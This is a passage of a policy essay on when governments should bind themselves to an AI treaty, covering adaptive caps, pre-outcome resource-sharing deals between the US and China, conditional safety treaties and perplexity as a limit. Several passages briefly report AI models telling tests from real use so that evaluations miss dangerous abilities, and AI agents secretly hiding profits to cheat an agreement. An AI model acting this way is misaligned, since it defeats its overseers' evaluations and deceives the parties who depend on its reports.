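*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, and learning by doing, which risks an irreversible expansion of something dangerous. In the model, the regulator knows less than the company, and the company does not bear the full harm or takes an outsized share of the gains. The regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the company can scale up that changes as evidence comes in. This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that gradual adoption is best for society when it can learn about the risks over time. These results support delaying the choice of a cap's final level,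 but not going without a cap, because companies would then set the pace of learning.

Governments may lack information even when it exists. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about their models private. They also note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities.

The second premise, that the evidence will bear on the choice, is plausible for some questions, such as whether countries can share AI's benefits without sharing the technology. But better evidence might not settle the argument. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, one participant complains that at least five years of discussion have produced no consensus on the right model of governance. That is only weak evidence against deferral, since five years of discussion can produce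 little new information. A more serious problem is that the central disagreement, over whether a much more capable system would be dangerous to everyone, may be impossible to resolve before someone builds one.

Evidence can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers, and that thresholds for training computation do not count this. A government that waited for good evidence on training computation might have received it just as it became less useful. A training cap locked in early could have become less useful for the same reason.

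The third premise, about the parties, is probably the weakest of the four. A state that waits for a treaty has no right to one later, as a landowner who waits still has a right to the land, because a treaty needs the consent of other states. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2004 paper by Adner and Levinthal, who warn that a series of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited loss, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Setting a date and a procedure for the later decision makes the right more credible, but it can't force any state to agree, least of all one that has gained a lead in the meantime.

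Defenders of deferral can reply that governments may become more willing to agree. A serious accident could persuade them to accept limits they reject today, in which case p might fall with time. Past negotiations are the best guide to which effect is stronger. But even willing governments need time. Maas notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, did not gain significantly stronger verification powers until 1997.

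The worked example unrealistically counts the harm done while waiting as zero. If an unregulated period did 5 points of harm, signing a treaty that the parties could revise half the time would beat waiting once p exceeded about 11%, rather than 17%. Some of the harm, such as that from the release of a dangerous open-weight model, would also be permanent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for deferring work on some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. That evidence might show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better way to deal with it. Deferral depends on safety research speeding up alongside AI development, so that people foresee the deferred risks before they materialise. For severe harms, the paper rejects waiting for conclusive evidence.

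*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should insert an extra period of safety research. A later period can be more productive because stronger models could help with the research, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves the earlier stages unprotected, and the pause itself carries more risk if the model is already dangerous. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date, and even then the loss of early protection can outweigh both benefits. If research is equally productive at any time and its results keep their value, it is best to do it first.

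Much less can go wrong in the meantime if governments put a temporary cap on training and defer only the permanent form.

### Two irreversibilities

Unlike Arrow and Fisher's landowner, who faces one irreversible choice, governments considering an AI treaty face two. They could lock themselves into a bad treaty, or they could let the technology reach a point of no return. This problem is familiar in environmental economics. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes an irreversible policy as a reason to act later or do less, and irreversible damage as a reason to act sooner or do more.

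In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example in which a society can stop emitting a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. It is slightly better to wait ten years and act only if the damage turns out to be high, which gains about $87 million over acting now. Acting now would still pass an ordinary cost–benefit test, because it would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage.

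This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Pindyck assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% does, the damage is harder to reverse, and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the society can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost. It becomes better than waiting once the society can recover about 75%. Canceling the policy corresponds to revising a treaty after signing it, so the case for waiting is weaker when a treaty is easier to undo.

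More uncertainty, however, strengthens the case for waiting in this model. If the damage could be either $0 or $40, the average is still $20, but the gain from waiting rises to $506 million because the society can avoid spending $2 billion on a policy it turns out not to need. The worse outcome doesn't affect the calculation, since the society would want the policy in that case anyway. Great uncertainty about the risks of AI is therefore not enough reason for governments to act early. The case for acting early depends on showing that the expected harm is large or that much of it is irreversible.

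Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. That finding may not apply to AI. Pollution usually builds up gradually and some of it disappears by itself, but copies of a released model do not disappear by themselves. The nearest equivalent to natural decay would be defenders catching up with what the model can do.

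How irreversible a treaty is depends on its terms. Governments can lift a cap on training, but they can't get back the years of progress they gave up or any AI chips they destroyed. A treaty that stores surplus chips under joint guard would be easier to undo than one that requires their destruction, though it would also be easier for a state to break out of.

### What the model leaves out

The worked example treats all the governments as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs, but real governments bargain with each other. A government might delay to build up its stock of chips before a cap applies, hide evidence that would weaken its position, or agree to a revision only in exchange for something else. The chance that someone blocks a revision therefore depends partly on how the parties behave and which voting rules they choose. The result that information is never harmful also applies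 only to a single decision-maker. When several states are negotiating, news about who is winning can prevent a deal they would otherwise have signed.

Power also shifts while governments wait. The example gives p a single value, but in practice p would change from year to year and depend on who was ahead. A state that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait besides learning which treaty is best. A revisable treaty can also worry a weaker state, because a stronger one might later use revisions to take away the weaker state's share of the benefits.

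The numbers also depend on value judgments that people disagree about. Someone who expects great benefits from AI might think a mistaken treaty is worse than none, and value a mismatch at −20 instead of 20. Lock-in is then worth 40 and waiting is worth up to 76, so lock-in is better only if p exceeds 47%. Someone who thinks unregulated AI could kill everyone might instead value the absence of a treaty at −100 rather than 0. Lock-in then beats waiting if p exceeds 13%, and a treaty that the parties can revise half the time beats waiting if p exceeds about 8%. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and on the chances of a later agreement, and still disagree about whether to wait.

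## The case for binding deals before the outcome is known

Forethought's March 2026 paper on post-AGI agreements argues for making some deals early, because news about who is winning can prevent them. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell one after the strike. Similarly, governments that postpone every lasting agreement until they know how AI turns out lose the chance to make deals that depend on the outcome being uncertain.

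The paper describes three kinds of deal. In the one that matters most for treaties, the United States and China agree to share future resources while either might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take nearly everything.

The other two are mainly for individuals. People can insure each other against the size of future wealth. Suppose the world is equally likely to become rich or stay poor, and Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if it becomes rich and 10 if it doesn't. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. If Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich world in exchange for 8 in the poor one, both are better off by their own standards. People can also trade on moral questions. Someone who cares about money mainly if a certain moral theory is true can arrange to have more of it in that case. Such trades offer less to great powers. If two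 powers are about equally rich, neither can do much better than double its holdings in the outcome it cares about, because the other has no more to sell.

### Splitting the prize in advance

Suppose two powers expect the race for advanced AI to leave the winner with 90 of 100 units of resources and the loser with 10. Each has an even chance of winning. Both value resources at the square root of the number of units, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. On this scale, 90 units are worth 9.49 and 10 units are worth 3.16. The gamble is worth the average, 6.32, which is also the value of a guaranteed 40 units. If the two pledge to split everything 50–50 whoever wins, each is certain to get 50 units, 10 more than the guaranteed amount that would match the gamble. The pledge produces no extra resources, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk of ending up with 10.

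After the race the loser would gladly sign, but the winner would give up 40 units and get nothing in return.

By the same arithmetic, a power can think it is more likely to win than lose and still agree to an even split beforehand. If it puts its chance of winning at p, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10 × (1 + 2p)² units. This equals the 50 units it would get from an even split when p is about 0.62. A power that rates its chances higher than that will refuse an even split, but it might still accept one that gives it more than half.

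| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other will accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | 57.6 | 25.6 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 78.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 88.8 | 10.4 | 0.8 |

The table assumes the two sides agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each wants at least 57.6 units, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. This could easily happen with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. They quote President Trump insisting in September 2026 that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". Chinese state media report a shrinking gap. Better shared measurements of AI capability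 would help if they convinced both sides that the race was close, but they could leave much less to bargain over if they revealed a clear leader.

A deal is more attractive in Forethought's own example, where the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser keeps 1, and both powers value each tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each power values the gamble the same as only 100 guaranteed units, and both prefer an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. This limit is higher than the 62% in the 90–10 example partly because the powers dislike risk more, which alone would raise the 62% to about 73%, and partly because the loser is left with almost nothing.

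The argument therefore depends on governments fearing defeat more than they want victory, and on defeat being very bad. A government that valued each unit of the winnings equally, and had an even chance of winning them all, would gain nothing by agreeing to an even split. Not everyone expects such a decisive win, either. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and they doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders don't expect the winner to take nearly everything, they have little reason to make concessions to insure against that outcome.

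However, both powers might lose the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes the chance of a shared catastrophe in a similar model, and finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better by joining a treaty. In the 90–10 example, a power with those odds would accept an even split if the race carried a 14% chance of leaving both sides with nothing and the agreement removed that danger. A promise to share the winnings would weaken one motive for racing but would not remove the danger, so the powers would also need to limit what they built.

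Forethought argues that delay reduces the expected bargaining surplus whatever the current odds. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning today, and next year's news will move that to either 50% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is 16.8 units today and will then be either 20 or 7.2, an average of 13.6. The average is lower because the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance closer. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

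The proof assumes that both sides see the same news and draw the same conclusions from it, and it covers only news about who will win. News about whether inspectors can detect cheating could make a later deal better, which is the usual benefit of waiting.

### Whether the winner would pay

A deal made before the outcome is known must still hold afterwards, when the winner knows that keeping its promise means giving up 40 units. No court can compel a superpower to comply. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken their earlier deals. *Law-Following AI 3*, a blog post on agreements made before AGI, mentions Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances that Russia later violated.

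A promise can be worth having even if it might be broken. If both powers are equally likely to break their promises, and signing has no downside in the meantime, any chance that the promises will be kept makes both better off. Trust matters much more to a power that knows it would keep its promise if it won but doubts that its rival would. That power would give up part of its winnings if it won and might get nothing if it lost. In the 90–10 example with even odds of winning, it should sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to keep its promise. Ukraine was in a still worse position because it handed over the weapons first and relied on the promise afterwards.

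Forethought suggests several ways to make promises hold. One is for the powers to grow in step, so that each can always punish small violations by the other. This works only if each can see the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on similar lines by limiting defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. But a state might build the decisive technology in secret, and a small lead could grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy model of accelerating growth in which two economies follow the same path but one starts slightly earlier. The leader is about 20 times as large at one point and about 150 times as large after the same interval again.

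Each power could also give AI systems the job of carrying out the deal or punishing violations, even against the wishes of the government that installed them. The two powers could also build a joint military force, controlled by AI, to enforce the terms. Historically, any enforcer strong enough to do this would have been the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides would be harder to corrupt, and is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods would work. None of them has a track record, and governments would have to trust them with nearly everything.

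AI agents could also help the winner cheat without openly breaking its word. In an example from *Law-Following AI 3*, two companies agree to split the profits from AGI. One company's AI earns money secretly and sends it straight to the shareholders, so it never appears in the accounts that the other company has a claim on. The post proposes something close to treaty-following AI, with a neutral inspector to check both companies' agents. In a dispute, neither company could use an AI lawyer unless the other had equal access to it. States could adopt similar terms, but a clear winner could expel the inspectors, just as it could break its other promises to states.

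### Those who are not at the table

Voluntary deals are easiest to defend when they benefit everyone who signs and harm nobody else. A deal between the United States and China to divide the world's future resources doesn't obviously meet that test. Only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and the resources might include sunlight captured in space and even other stars, which neither country owns.

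Scher and colleagues are wary of adding many members to the Executive Council that governs their draft agreement because small groups can decide faster, although other states could join the agreement itself. Letting so few governments decide makes some sense for an emergency cap on training, but it is much harder to justify for permanent shares, because most states would be bound by a division they had no say in. Those states might still prefer two dominant powers to one. Forethought argues that even two rival systems would allow comparison, competition and some chance of leaving one for the other, while a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everybody.

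A deal between the two leading powers may leave plenty for other countries. In Forethought's example at even odds, each power needs only a little more than 100 of the 10,000 units to prefer a deal to the race, so the two could give away most of the rest and still be better off. In the 90–10 example, they could give away at most 20 units out of 100. Other countries also have their best chance of getting a share before the race is decided, while the leading powers still want insurance and perhaps need help verifying a deal. More powers could join for the same reason, since, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, an actor with a 20% chance of controlling everything should generally prefer a guaranteed 20%.

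Citizens may also lose out if their governments sign, or let them sign, deals they don't understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

### Contracts for outcomes nobody can picture

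*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, which Cullen O'Keefe wrote for GovAI as a law student, distinguishes uncertainty from indeterminacy. Parties face uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but not which will happen, as with a coin toss. The paper treats this as the easier problem, and two powers can divide 100 units if they know what a unit is. Parties face indeterminacy when they don't know what the possible outcomes are, like someone about to roll a die from a closed bag without knowing how many sides it has. Even a certain outcome can be unfamiliar, as when people know they are going to Uzbekistan but have very little idea what it will be like.

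If negotiators know the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, and there aren't too many, they can write down who owes what in each. They can't do this for outcomes that haven't occurred to them, and they may badly misjudge the value of ones they can't imagine. Forethought gives the example of the radio spectrum, a resource few people foresaw. In the early twentieth century nobody could legally own part of it, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction raised more than $600 million. A treaty from 1900 that divided the world's resources item by item would have left the spectrum out.

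Dividing resources by percentage is safer than listing what each party gets. The 62% limit in the worked example is the same for 100 units or a million, provided that the proportions the winner and loser would take don't change with the total. But the parties must still define what they are dividing, and they may come to want different things from it.

O'Keefe mainly proposes signing a binding agreement now but leaving some decisions until after the upheaval, with standards set in advance for whoever makes them. The report takes five tools for this from contract and treaty law.

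With an option, one party pays to keep an offer open. For example, a buyer might pay a landowner $100 to keep an offer to sell at $5,000 open for 30 days, and use that time to find out whether the land is worth the price. A country that is behind in AI might similarly buy the right to use a leading country's computing power later at a fixed price. It could then accept or decline the offer, but not change its terms.

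Doctrines of impossibility release parties from a contract when events destroy one of its basic assumptions. If fire destroys a grain elevator, the builder who agreed to repair it is excused. Extra expense is usually not enough. If war closes the Suez Canal and a ship must sail 13,000 miles instead of 10,000, its owner must still deliver at the agreed price. When O'Keefe wrote, the equivalent plea in treaty law, a fundamental change of circumstances, had never succeeded in court. States that expect AI to transform their situation would be unwise to rely on it.

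Negotiators can also use a general standard instead of a precise rule. American courts have enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because they could judge the marketing by the publishing industry's practices. They refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use "their best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because they had nothing to measure those efforts against. AI safety has few settled practices, so a treaty that required "adequate safeguards" would need to specify whose practices counted.

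A renegotiation clause obliges the parties to talk again when circumstances change. But some tribunals have held that an obligation to negotiate does not require the parties to agree, and a party whose bargaining position has collapsed may get much worse terms the second time. O'Keefe proposes a default term that restores the original balance if the talks fail, such as a heavy payment by the stronger side. In the 90–10 example, the winner would owe 40 units unless the two agreed on something else. The loser would then have 50 units to fall back on in the negotiation instead of 10, at least in principle.

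The parties can also let a third party decide, such as an arbitrator, a technical expert whose decision binds them, or a standing panel like those that follow large construction projects from the start. Experts are usually quicker and cheaper than courts, which suits technical questions about AI. But the parties still need a way to enforce an expert's decision.

Most of these tools come from private law, where a court can usually make a reluctant party pay. They are useful when states want to keep an agreement but no longer know what it requires, and much less useful when the winner knows its obligations and refuses to meet them.

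### Safeguards against a bad early deal

Forethought accepts that people would be making very consequential decisions before they were wise enough, but it distinguishes regret from a mistake. A homeowner whose house never burns down may regret buying insurance, even though buying it was sensible. It is a mistake, however, for someone to sell their share of the future because they never considered what they could do with it, and they may be unable to earn the wealth back.

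The paper proposes safeguards mainly for private deals. Each party would have to pass a test showing that it understood the stakes. An impartial body could void a deal that was clearly ill-conceived given what the parties could have known at the time. These grounds would be wider than the duress or mistake that courts recognise now. Society could also cap what anyone may stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

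The first two would be hard to apply to great powers. Nobody can examine the American or Chinese government, though their legislatures could insist on long public scrutiny before ratification. A voiding clause could give the winner an excuse to escape the deal, because a side that no longer wants to meet its obligations has a strong incentive to claim that the deal was ill-conceived. A safer version would require the consent of both sides or a ruling from an adjudicator they had chosen before either was ahead.

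A capped pledge works better between states. If the winner in the 90–10 example pledges 20 units instead of 40, the final division is 70–30, and each side's prospects are worth as much to it as a guaranteed 47.9 units. This smaller pledge provides almost four-fifths of the benefit of an even split, because the first units matter most to the loser, yet the winner gives up only half as much. A pledge of 4 units provides almost a quarter of the benefit, and the winner gives up a tenth as much. Powers more confident of winning would also sign. The highest chance of winning at which a power would still agree rises from 62% for an even split to about 67% for a pledge of 20 units and 73% for a pledge of 4.

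A bad early deal could also last longer than a good one. The winner most wants to escape a pledge to share when the pledge is most valuable to the loser, so it needs strong enforcement. A pact between two powers to divide the world at everyone else's expense might need hardly any, because both would want to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could allow commitments that bind indefinitely. Such commitments would make a winner's promise believable, but they would also make a foolish or unjust promise permanent. This is a strong reason to start with a modest guarantee that the parties are free to add to.

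### Terms that benefit from ignorance

The case for binding early is strongest for terms that mainly divide power or wealth between the eventual winner and everyone else. A guaranteed minimum for the loser is probably the best candidate. It requires less trust than an even split, and the parties can express it as a percentage without predicting what the future economy will contain. Early agreement also suits promises of access to AI's benefits and guarantees of a state's security or independence, because a clear leader would have much less reason to offer them. Fixed shares are also easier to agree on early, but they raise harder questions about who gets a share and what the total includes.

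The case for an early ban on using AI to seize power is even stronger. Almost everyone gains from a ban while nobody knows who will be able to seize power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think unanimous agreement may be possible only during that period. Waiting for more advanced AI to solve the problem would not work if someone had already used a less advanced system to take control of a country or company, because that person would probably control the later AI too. The ban should therefore cover domestic coups and takeovers as well as attempts to dominate other states. Enforcement is again the weak point, but a ban in force before anyone has an overwhelming lead gives others a clear reason to resist early.

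Two commenters on a forum copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* would go further. One suggests that the United States and China should jointly build a single superintelligence with values they both accept, which could also solve the enforcement problem. The other would much prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely. Either deal might be easier to sign while neither country knows who would win, but which deal is right depends on whether anyone can make such a system safe.

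The insurance argument gives little reason to fix technical thresholds early. Whether a training cap should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP depends on what models trained with that much compute can do, and negotiators who know more about this can choose a better number. The number does affect who wins, since a low cap may preserve a leader's advantage or stop it from growing. Two rivals who don't yet know which of them a change will favour could more easily agree on who will set the cap, what evidence that body must use, and what happens if it can't decide.

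## Adaptive governance: tying rules to later evidence

The core of adaptive governance is deciding in advance who may change a cap and on what evidence. Managers of fisheries, forests and wildlife developed the approach long before anyone applied it to AI, because they also had to set limits on things they did not fully understand.

### From natural resources to AI

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described the original method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Fishery managers have to act before they fully understand the fishery, so Holling's group proposed treating each policy as an experiment, in which managers predict the policy's effects, measure what happens, and revise the policy if the prediction fails. The United States has regulated duck hunting in roughly this way since 1995. Officials count breeding mallards and prairie ponds,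 then use a table to find how long a hunting season those counts allow. The table is based on several rival models of the duck population, and officials give more weight to the models that predicted the latest count well.

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, extended the idea from managing a resource to governing the people who use it. They argue that fixed rules tend to fail because the people who write them rely too much on what they know at the time. They also list conditions that make shared resources easier to govern, including cheap monitoring and only moderate change in technology. AI clearly changes too fast to meet the technology condition, and hidden computing clusters make it doubtful that monitoring would be cheap.

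*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) applies the approach to AI. Reuel and Undheim complain that legislators usually leave a law unchanged for five or ten years after writing it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add a clause on general-purpose models halfway through the negotiations. If those models had become popular after the Act became law, it might have done little to regulate them. Reuel and Undheim propose that governments set binding minimum standards and revise them on a schedule. Government committees of permanent officials and invited outside experts would lead the revisions, and the original law would include a faster procedure for putting their recommendations into force.

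In one of its examples, the paper wrongly criticises the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for having no provision for updates. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the Act delegates revision of the threshold to the EU's AI Office.

Reuel and Undheim accept that their approach has four risks. Rapid revision can leave loopholes and too little time for careful analysis. Companies may not know which rules they will face next year, and industry may capture the process. They propose remedies for each risk, such as reviews by independent boards, set periods for deeper analysis and public consultation, published timetables, and transition periods in which both the old and the new rules are valid. But most of these remedies slow the process, and speed is the main reason to adopt the approach.

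### The cycle, step by step

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and its members want to adjust the cap as evidence accumulates. They have to choose indicators of danger, assess them, use the assessment to decide on a new cap, put it into effect, and check whether the change worked. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Negotiators choose the indicators or delegate the choice to a technical body. A useful indicator rises with the danger, does so early enough for someone to act, and can be measured even by a suspicious rival. Training computation is easy to measure but becomes a worse indicator of danger each year as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other things to track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides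 its computing power between uses. The first two are closer to what people fear about an intelligence explosion, but at present only insiders can measure them, so negotiators may settle for whatever is easiest to count. Companies may also try to evade a rule based on a single number. Reuel and Undheim expect them to split a model into several products, each trained to just below the threshold.

Someone must then take the measurements. Developers know their own models best, but they have a stake in the result. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Even independent testers have trouble, because a small change in a question's wording can significantly change a model's score. The British AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

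A decision rule specifies what follows from a finding. Negotiators do best to write it beforehand, because otherwise they will have to repeat the whole argument with each new finding. Test results are easy to overinterpret. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

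Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags nine of them along with 18 of the 90 safe ones. Only a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, while just one of the 73 unflagged models is. A flag from such a test would justify a temporary pause and a closer look, but hardly a permanent ban.

Changing the cap requires a body with the legal power to do so, and treaties provide several procedures for this. A member with a veto can block the change. The new cap must also become binding on companies. If the United States and China each need new domestic rules before the lower cap binds anyone, it will have no force until the slower country has adopted its rules.

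Governments are most likely to skip the last step, checking whether a change worked, which requires a prediction written down when the change was made. A technical body could predict that no new model under the cap will exceed a certain score on hacking tests in the next year. If one does, either the cap is too loose or computation is no longer a good guide to hacking ability. AI regulators will still learn more slowly than duck managers, who get a new count each year, and if no disaster happens under a cap, nobody can be sure that the cap prevented one.

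### Automatic triggers and discretionary review

A trigger can change a rule automatically, or it can require a committee to meet. An automatic change is faster and much harder to lobby against once a finding has been made. It also causes less diplomatic friction. If Chinese officials used their own judgment to demand a halt to an American model, many people in Washington would see a hostile act. They would probably resent the halt less if it followed from a threshold that both governments had accepted years earlier, when neither knew whose model would cross it first.

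But if an automatic trigger's indicator stops tracking the danger, the trigger will fire at the wrong models or not at all, and nobody will have the authority to correct it. A committee can consider things the drafters never imagined, but it can also postpone a decision indefinitely, and it will be under the most pressure to do so when a pause would cost somebody billions of dollars.

Treaty drafters can combine the two by making quick changes provisional, like the 30-day emergency caps in the MIRI draft. Similarly, a flagged test result could automatically start a pause of some weeks, after which officials would have to justify extending it. The length of the pause matters a great deal because a developer can tolerate a three-week delay from a false alarm, but if false alarms regularly cause six-month delays, governments will soon find reasons to ignore the trigger.

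### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that relies more on continuing judgment than on fixed limits. It doesn't forbid any amount of training compute outright, but a developer that exceeds a compute threshold may continue only while its model passes inspection. Negotiators therefore don't have to predict, when they sign, how large a model must be to be dangerous.

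AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other metrics. They would repeatedly test any model above the threshold during its development, with enough access to examine its inner workings. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has kept the risk below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the treaty would need both the United States and China as members.

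The proposal does not settle what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They are supposed to be convinced that it does not, but governments must order a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With today's tests, the institutes will often be unsure. If training can continue in such cases, the treaty is much weaker than it looks, but if training must pause, the treaty could come close to a ban on models above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe both views of who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti looks for tests that would plainly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce positive evidence of safety, though they admit that nobody can yet provide the ideal kind.

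"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

Another question is whose institute decides. Oxford researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in their own country, and would have to recognise each other's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's judgment of American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's judgment of Chinese ones. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Scholefield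 and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Inspections would help with chips and data centres, but much less with the judgment about risk on which the treaty depends.

### Perplexity as a basis for limits

In late 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began a public argument about whether perplexity could support a limit on AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity and proposed it as a metric that developers could share. Eight days later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December.

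Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a huge amount of text and learns to guess each next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test it, engineers take text the model has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise is the model's loss:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

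Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so L is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

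Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens and longer codes to unlikely ones. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression, and expects more of them as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If those figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the average uncertainty per token is about the same as for a coin toss.

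Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In the terms of the cycle, OpenAI has offered an indicator and part of a decision rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the November post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but Downes is right that it limits nothing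 until someone sets the number.

Perplexity has the advantage over a compute threshold of reflecting better algorithms, since it falls whether a developer uses more chips or uses them better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment making this point from an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss is also available early, and Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore stop a training run before it produced a dangerous model, which a test of the finished model cannot do.

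Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks. The most serious is that loss covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from rewards. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

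OpenAI's data support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, with a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A treaty that used perplexity as its only indicator would have missed several years of progress and then started to work again. The curve is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text.

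The second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without the model being any weaker. Rivals would find it hard to prove that this was deliberate, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply, which says developers might use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit could then hold for a year and be followed by a jump.

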